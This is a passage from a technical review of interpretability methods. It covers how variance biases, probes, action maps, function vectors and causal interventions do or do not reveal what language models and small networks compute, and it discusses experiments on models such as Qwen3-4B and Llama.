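In trained networks, some of the information the network uses accounts for much less variance than the rest. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was the parity of four other inputs. The network output both perfectly on new data, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

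These figures allow a rough estimate of what a proximity test for parity would find. If the total variance is 1, a difference in the easy feature adds 4 × 0.50 = 2.0 to the squared distance between two states, and a difference in parity adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the remaining variance is unrelated to either feature, it adds 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 on average:

| Pair | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same parity, different easy feature | 2.9 |
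| Different parity, same easy feature | 1.1 |
| Same parity, same easy feature | 0.9 |

Comparing the first two rows would make the network appear to separate inputs with the same parity. Comparing the last two gives the right result, but only by a small margin. The first pair also isn't equivalent for the network's whole task, because the network has to report the easy feature too.

The hard feature, parity, had little variance, but the network still relied on it. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the hidden states along the parity direction, the network's answers about parity flipped without its answers about the easy feature flipping too. These pushes could be much smaller than those needed to flip answers about the easy feature.

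Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since the easy feature dominated less when the network learned parity first. A network also has more ways to represent a complex feature, which can spread it over several patterns. Rarer features explained less variance too. In the output part of a transformer, the same was true of features that the model had to produce later in a sequence. The bias isn't universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and training with both the Adam optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units) slightly favoured hard features.

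The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare a network that output both features with networks that output only one. The two-feature network looked very similar to the networks trained on the easy feature and very different from those trained on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other.

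Changing the measure may not solve this. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes that no external standard defines a good similarity score, so researchers can only check a measure against controls within their own comparison. It also cites a finding that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular way to compare sets of hidden states, can be pushed to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that common measures often disagree, and that CKA is biased upward with few samples and many dimensions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for biases of this kind and finds that the evidence for different models developing similar representations depends on whether the measure is global or local.

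*Contravariance Theory* (2026) agrees that CKA and representational similarity analysis respond to factors irrelevant to the task, but argues that a correction can reveal the geometry that matters. Most of this debate concerns comparisons between systems, but a paired-state test within one network also depends on what its distance measure ignores.

### Equivalence that a network computes only on request

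A language model may also recognise that two sentences mean the same thing without giving them similar hidden states. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) used pairs of English sentences that share most of their words, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings. Deng matched the amount of overlap in the two groups so that shared wording couldn't distinguish them. When 20 language models read each sentence separately, the cosine similarity of the last hidden states distinguished the groups with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

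Deng then put both sentences in one prompt and trained a linear probe on the final hidden state. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 0.96. It fell to about 0.5 when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, so the probe was responding to the relation between the two sentences. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 for a linear probe given the two sentences' separate hidden states.

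The token vectors of the separately processed sentences still contained some of the necessary information. A small network trained on 49,000 pairs to compare these vectors scored between 0.68 and 0.87, but it needed about forty times as many pairs as the probe on the combined prompt. So a failed proximity test doesn't show that a model can't recognise equivalence. The probe's result on the combined prompt also doesn't show that a model treats equivalent inputs alike when it processes them separately, because the model may compute the relation only when both are present.

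### When a probe finds the format

A probe can detect information that raw distances don't show. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tested how well nearest neighbours in three language models reflected which of 30 personas a dialogue belonged to. With ordinary cosine similarity, the AUROC was 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. A projection trained on persona labels raised it to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance gave a slightly lower AUROC than using all of them.

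Similarly, *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a linear probe could identify which of two datasets a model had trained on more recently, but the signal lay in directions with little variance. The average similarity between hidden states from the two datasets was usually higher than the average similarity among those from the more recent dataset.

A probe trained on labels can learn to detect anything that correlates with them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the benchmarks also differed in vocabulary and layout, and one offered two answer options where the others offered four. After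 Sahoo and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label in this design. Removing one also removes the average differences between the types, whatever caused them, so a result near chance was almost guaranteed. Sahoo and colleagues also pushed the hidden states from one type toward another, and 5 of 20 random directions had at least as large an effect (p = 0.286). This result doesn't support the idea that the model uses these differences to reason, but comparing against only 20 random directions is a coarse test.

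The experiment does show that the original probe result can't distinguish reasoning from format. A better control would put different types of reasoning into the same format, and the same type into several formats. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses another control, comparing probes for reasoning operations with classifiers given only the text. The hidden-state probes did better in all three models, by 0.041 to 0.097 in AUROC. So they picked up information that the text classifiers missed, though a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

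### Copied, mixed and computed values

Even with the format fixed, a probe that reads a value may be computing it from copies of the inputs, like the traces of single digits that Merin found at the end of word problems. Merin could read those digits reliably only by comparing otherwise identical problems. An ordinary probe, given one problem at a time, never got more than 52% right, even after training on about 45,000 questions. A probe's failure to read a value is therefore poor evidence that the value is absent.

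Merin tests whether hidden states encode a value such as a+b, or only copies of the input digits, by comparing a linear probe on the hidden states with the same probe on the digits. If the hidden states do no better, copies of the digits could explain the result. If they do better, the network has combined the inputs, but it may only have mixed them in a way that makes many functions readable. Merin then uses the matched addition and subtraction problems to check whether the readable value depends on the operation.

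A value can pass all these tests and still be ambiguous. In the looped language model Ouro-1.4B, Merin found a trace of the intermediate value a+b in problems that ask for a+b−c. The trace explained less than 1% of the remaining variance, but it did follow the operation. However, a+b also equals the final answer plus c, so the network might have computed a+b on the way to the answer, or it might have held the answer and a copy of c.

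A value can also be readable from a hidden state without the network using it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. At the end of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, but replacing the whole hidden state at that position had no effect on the answer through layer 20. Merin also replaced only the part of the hidden state at the city's name that represented the country, leaving the copy of the name in place. The model then gave the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

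Leaving the copy in place is an important control. In a different task, replacing the directions for an intermediate value changed what the model wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% when Merin excluded the copied digit. Excluding copies can also remove much of the value itself. In one set of tests, only 35 to 54% of the value's directions remained, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence about whether the network uses the value.

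## What must be shown beyond closeness?

Even if a parity network gave 11 and 00 close hidden states and the controls ruled out every misleading explanation, we wouldn't know whether the network's answer depends on those states, since Merin found values that a model stored at one position but did not use there. We also wouldn't know whether reading a 1 always changes the hidden state in the same way, so that a single function could describe the flip.

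Interventions test whether the network uses what its hidden states encode, and action maps test whether a common rule relates the paired states. Yang tried both on one language model in August 2026, and they succeeded at different layers.

### Filling and emptying containers

Yang gave Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, short descriptions of containers. A container is empty, red, blue, green or yellow, and five actions either empty it or fill it with one of the colours. For each action a, Yang fitted an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

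A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt before the action. The map's output is a prediction of h′, the hidden state at the last token once the action has happened. The score compares the size of the miss with the distance that the state really moved:

error = ‖A_a(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

A perfect map scores 0, and a map that leaves the state unchanged scores 1. Yang set the pass mark at 0.50 in advance.

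Each hidden state has 2,560 numbers, so W_a has about 6.6 million entries, but Yang had only 500 training pairs for each action. A map that large could reproduce its training pairs without capturing anything general. Yang therefore fitted the maps on four containers, used a fifth to choose settings, and tested them on two others. The colours and main sentence templates stayed the same, so the test covers generalisation only to new containers.

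### Can anything pass the test?

A high error could mean that the model has no such maps, or that the method can't find them. To check the method, Yang built artificial hidden states for which exact maps exist. These states represent the 120 possible orders of five objects. Each state combines a 5-by-5 table of 0s and 1s, which gives the order, with seven numbers for context that no action changes. A fixed transformation spreads these numbers over 64 coordinates. Swapping two objects swaps two rows of the table, which a matrix can do exactly.

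Yang fitted maps for ten swaps on 80 of the orders and tested them on the other 40. The errors for one swap, two swaps, and a swap followed by its inverse were all below 10⁻⁷. To test commutativity, Yang computed the commutator, A_b(A_a(h)) − A_a(A_b(h)), which should be zero when the order of two actions doesn't matter. Its size perfectly separated the pairs of swaps that commute from those that don't.

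Yang then distorted the artificial states to see which failures the test would catch. In one version, the swaps were still exact but the held-out states used different coordinates. At the strongest setting, the one-step error rose to 0.81 and the two-step error to 1.05, although a probe still read every state correctly. A network that has the operation could therefore fail the test because it applies the operation in different coordinates for different inputs. In another version, Yang bent all the states slightly, so no affine map could be exact. The errors rose only to about 0.01, so passing the test doesn't show that the true map is affine.

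### Good maps in one layer, causal effects in another

At layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, a probe identified a container's contents 83% of the time, compared with 21% for a control with random labels. Yang also replaced hidden states at the last token to make the container appear to hold something else. The causal effect in the table is how much further this moved the model's scores toward the new answer than a replacement with the wrong contents did. The unit is the logit, the raw score that a model gives each possible next token:

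| Layer | One-step error | Two-step error | Causal effect (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | none detected |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.73 | none detected |
| 28 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| 36 | 0.55 | not tested | 4.3 to 4.6 |

An effect of 2.3 logits multiplies the odds of the new answer by about ten, so the state at layer 28 affects the model's answer.

The one-step result for that layer is close to the pass mark. Of the 15 combinations of action and dataset, 4 had errors below 0.50, and all 15 would have passed at a mark of 0.58. Adding the fifth container to the fitting data lowered the average error to 0.47. A map that only adds the average shift for each action had an error of 0.92. The affine maps therefore capture a good part of what a single action does.

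The maps failed when chained. To predict the state after two actions, Yang applied one map to the output of the other and got an error of 0.81. A single map fitted directly to both actions had an error of 0.44, so the end state was fairly predictable from the starting state. Even applying only the second action's map worked better than the chain, with an error of 0.69. The second map can be used alone because filling a container with blue overwrites whatever was there, which also makes composition unusually easy in this task.

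The maps did carry some information about order. For all ten pairs of actions, chaining the maps in the right order gave a lower error than chaining them in the wrong order, by 0.09 on average. Most of the difference came from pairs that included emptying, and for two fillings it was only 0.02. The commutators were also larger on average for two actions on the same container than for actions on different containers, as they should be, but only 45% of the matched pairs showed this pattern. Yang did not run the inverse test on the language model because the model failed a preliminary check of its behaviour.

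Layer 4 has the best maps but no detected causal effect, possibly because its hidden states mostly reflect recent words. In prompts where the last colour mentioned was not the container's current colour, a probe at layer 4 was right only about 25% of the time, barely better than a probe with shuffled labels. Inserting 64 neutral tokens before the question raised the one-step error from 0.30 to 0.43. But maps fitted to averages of the input token vectors did not pass either, so Yang leaves the explanation open. Another possible and simpler cause of the missing effect, familiar from the Othello interventions, is that later layers bring in unaltered information from earlier tokens.

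These results come from four layers of one pretrained model, though Yang repeated the experiment with three generated datasets. The tests of composition used only affine maps on last-token states, so the model might still implement the actions with nonlinear maps or by using attention to combine information from several tokens.

### Perfect rankings from bad maps

Yang also trained small transformers on artificial worlds with known rules. In one, a state is a point on an 11-by-11 grid that wraps around at the edges, and ten actions shift the point or transform its coordinates. Of the 45 pairs of actions, 21 commute. In all nine trained networks, the size of the commutator of the actions' maps separated commuting from non-commuting pairs with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet the same maps failed tests of one-step prediction, composition and inverses.

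If the maps for "right" and "up" each move the hidden state only half as far as they should, going right and then up still leads to the same point as going up and then right. The maps commute perfectly, but the point is wrong. The grid networks were also poor models of their world. They were right more than 99% of the time on sequences of the length they had trained on, but only about 7% of the time on longer ones.

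An untrained network can have misleadingly low errors. At the start of training, one grid network had errors of 0.09 for one step and 0.12 for two, although a probe could identify the state only 3% of the time. After training, the probe was right 89.5% of the time, but the errors had risen to 0.81 and 0.92. The untrained network gave every input nearly the same hidden state, so any map whose output stayed near that point had a small error. For these worlds, Yang divided the error by a fixed measure of spread, which did not adjust for how close together the hidden states were.

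In the other world, the states are the 120 orders of five objects, and the larger networks learned the task well enough for a fair test. Their maps had an error of 0.26 on the states used for fitting and 0.79 on new ones. This gap could appear even if a network updated its state perfectly. In the artificial hidden states of the positive control, the tables for the 120 orders span only 17 dimensions, so 80 of them are enough to determine what a swap does to the rest. If a network gave each order its own independent direction, an exact linear map would exist for every swap, but fitting a map to 80 orders would not determine what the swap does to the other 40.

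### Why chained maps go wrong

A chain can fail even if each map is good, because the second map may receive inputs unlike those used to fit it. Serval measured this effect in four image encoders, pretrained networks that turn pictures into vectors. The task was again to predict the difference that the order of two operations makes, on a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than predicting no difference. For enlarging and shifting photographs, one layer of the encoder DINOv2 gave these scores:

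| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| One map fitted directly to the difference | 0.83 |
| Chained maps, fitted on original and already transformed photographs | 0.65 |
| The same average difference for every photograph | 0.36 |
| Chained maps, fitted on original photographs only | −0.43 |

The direct map beat the chain of maps fitted on original images in all 24 comparisons that Serval made. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because the two methods agreed to within 0.02 on artificial data with exact affine maps and the same sample sizes. In the table, fitting the maps partly on transformed photographs recovered most of the loss, but it barely helped when parts of the picture moved in and out of view.

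The networks that track five objects also had trouble with chaining. When Yang gave the second map the true intermediate state instead of the first map's prediction, the two-step error on new states fell from 0.84 to 0.54. Some of the language model's 0.81 error may therefore have built up along the chain rather than come from the lack of a reusable operation.

### Combinations that never occur in training

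An experimenter can also withhold combinations of operations from the network itself. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) uses a task with two separate sets of three objects, which have 36 possible arrangements in total. Each of the four moves rearranges one set. In training, a certain move on the first set never comes directly before or after a certain move on the second. Every test sequence contains this adjacent pair in both orders, so a network that had only memorised the effects of adjacent moves would not have learned the effect of this pair.

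Lee trained a recurrent model on sequences of eight moves, and it then gave the correct final arrangement for all 250 test sequences of 1,048,576 moves. Three comparison models with a similar output stage got 2, 3 and 6 right, while guessing would get about 7. The order of the withheld moves doesn't affect the result because they act on different sets, but Lee found the same pattern after withholding moves that act on the same set.

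The comparison models' failure is little evidence about the effect of the withheld pair. They also scored at chance on a separate task with six answers in which order matters, so they may be unable to track order with this much training. Lee's model also had the advantages of extra training signals about individual moves and of rounding its final hidden state to the nearest of the 36 valid arrangements. Lee doesn't disclose what kind of hidden state the model uses, so its inner workings are hard to check. The experiment is good evidence that a network designed to compose operations can do so over very long sequences, but not that ordinary training produces such a network.

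Lee also softened the rounding, so that the model blends several arrangements instead of choosing one. The homomorphism error in the table compares the state for a long sequence with the combination of the states for its two parts. The commutator gap measures how clearly the model registers that the order of certain moves matters:

| Softness of rounding | Correct final states | Homomorphism error | Commutator gap |
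|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.0006 | 8.5 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0.19 | 8.2 |
| 1.00 | 6% | 3.0 | 4.3 |

From the first row to the second, the model stops working, but the commutator gap hardly changes. As in Yang's grid networks, sensitivity to order is a poor indicator of whether the operations compose correctly.

### Negation and other changes to a sentence

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, used it to look for operations in four language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. For example, if a company hired three new engineers last month, it follows that "the company hired new engineers". They changed the second sentence with one of six operations:

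| Operation | Changed sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers | contradiction |
| Antonymy | The company fired new engineers | contradiction |
| Quantification | The company hired no new engineers | contradiction |
| Abstraction | The company hired new staff | neutral |
| Specification | The company hired new software engineers | neutral |
| Co-hyponymy (a different term from the same category) | The company hired new designers | neutral |

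Subtracting the original sentence's hidden state from the changed sentence's gave a difference for each of 1,800 pairs. At the best layers, a classifier identified the operation from this difference with 85 to 99% accuracy. The label alone can't explain this accuracy, because three operations lead to each label, so a classifier given only the label would be right a third of the time. The wording might explain more of it, because a negated sentence usually contains a word such as "not", and Merin found that every word varied in a prompt left a readable trace at the end.

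The directions for different operations overlapped. Aljaafari and colleagues found the four main directions for each operation, then compared how strongly that operation's changes appeared along them with how strongly the other operations' changes did. At the best layers, the average ratio was between 1.2 and 2.1, where 1 means no difference. For negation and antonymy, it was sometimes below 1.

They also steered the models by adding an operation's direction to the hidden states for original sentences. In three models, this could shift the answer to the label for that operation. Gemma-4B barely responded, although it had the most distinct directions. Some directions also changed the answers for other operations. In the largest case, the direction for specification changed the answers for antonymy about 11 percentage points more often than a random direction did.

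Successful steering doesn't show that an action map exists. A vector might push a model toward "contradiction" without producing a state close to the hidden state of a negated sentence. Adding one vector to every hidden state is the affine map with W_a fixed as the identity, and in Yang's container task the error of such a map was 92% of the distance the state moved.

### Vectors that specify an operation

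Language models can also infer an operation from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will probably continue with "dirty". A task vector is a hidden state taken from the last arrow of such a prompt (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025). A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads. Inserting either vector into a prompt without the examples can make the model perform the task on a new word.

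*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether function vectors just make certain output words more likely. Adding a different vector that boosted the same words by the same amounts did not reproduce the function vectors' full effect. Function vectors also had almost no effect when inserted in late layers, presumably because the remaining layers could no longer carry out the task. The paper concludes that these vectors are "references to functions". These results are good evidence that a hidden state can specify which operation to apply, though the rest of the network still has to carry it out.

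*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar division in a small transformer trained on sequences with different transition rules. Results from linear decoders suggested that the model's task vectors encoded which known rule was likely to apply, rather than the transition probabilities themselves.

Later work gives reason to doubt that a function vector represents an operation independently of the prompt's format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven tasks, such as finding antonyms and forming plurals. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A paired-state test across formats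 would therefore fail on these vectors, even though they demonstrably drive the model's behaviour.

Opiełka and colleagues also chose attention heads by whether their outputs were similar for the same task in different formats. They call the sum of these outputs a "concept vector". Of the 20 heads that scored highest for closeness and the 20 with the strongest causal effects, at most 4 were the same in any of the four models. In one test, the prompt was ambiguous between finding an antonym and translating into French. They added antonym vectors from different sources and recorded which token became more likely after "salty":

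| Source of the vector | Largest increase with the function vector | Largest increase with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French examples | the start of a French word, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple-choice examples | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

Concept vectors transferred better between formats than function vectors did, but generally had weaker effects when the formats matched. Selecting heads for closeness therefore finds largely different heads in the same model than selecting them for causal influence.

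A weak overall effect can also result from strong effects that partly cancel out. Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some candidate heads support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings.

It is still unclear how far function vectors extend to chains of operations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples, but it studies only simple mappings and leaves compositional reasoning to future work. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers define task vectors in several ways, which has sometimes led to contradictory results.

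### When an intervention leaves the normal range

Interventions can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of mixing eventually produces unnatural states for almost any shape, and reports finding such states with three common intervention methods.

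This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the unusual part of the state. But it can also activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units. The network answers A if their outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The intervention adds the average difference between the A states and the B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

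| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

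Both interventions produce the answer A, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Producing A is therefore not enough to confirm that the added vector is how the network represents A.

Measuring how far an altered state is from natural ones can fail to detect interventions that depend on hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state identified those interventions with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Their altered states were, if anything, closer to natural ones than those of interventions that succeeded without the pathways.

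Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping the units in those layers within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual units outside their normal ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some of these cases, but no method was reliable in all of them.

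Another approach is to train the intervention to keep altered states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty for altered states that differ from natural states with the intended properties. A small penalty made the altered states more natural without reducing the intervention's success, but they note that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Action maps avoid the problem because testing them doesn't require feeding an artificial state back into the network. Yang compared each predicted state with the one the network actually produced.

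Hidden pathways seem to be rare in ordinary interventions. Liu and Chen found that in unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their normal ranges. The exception was a method that searches for an effective direction after the experimenter excludes the most obvious ones. With only a few directions excluded, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied heavily on such units. These figures cover only pathways the check can detect. Among planted pathways that kept every unit within its normal range, it detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes.
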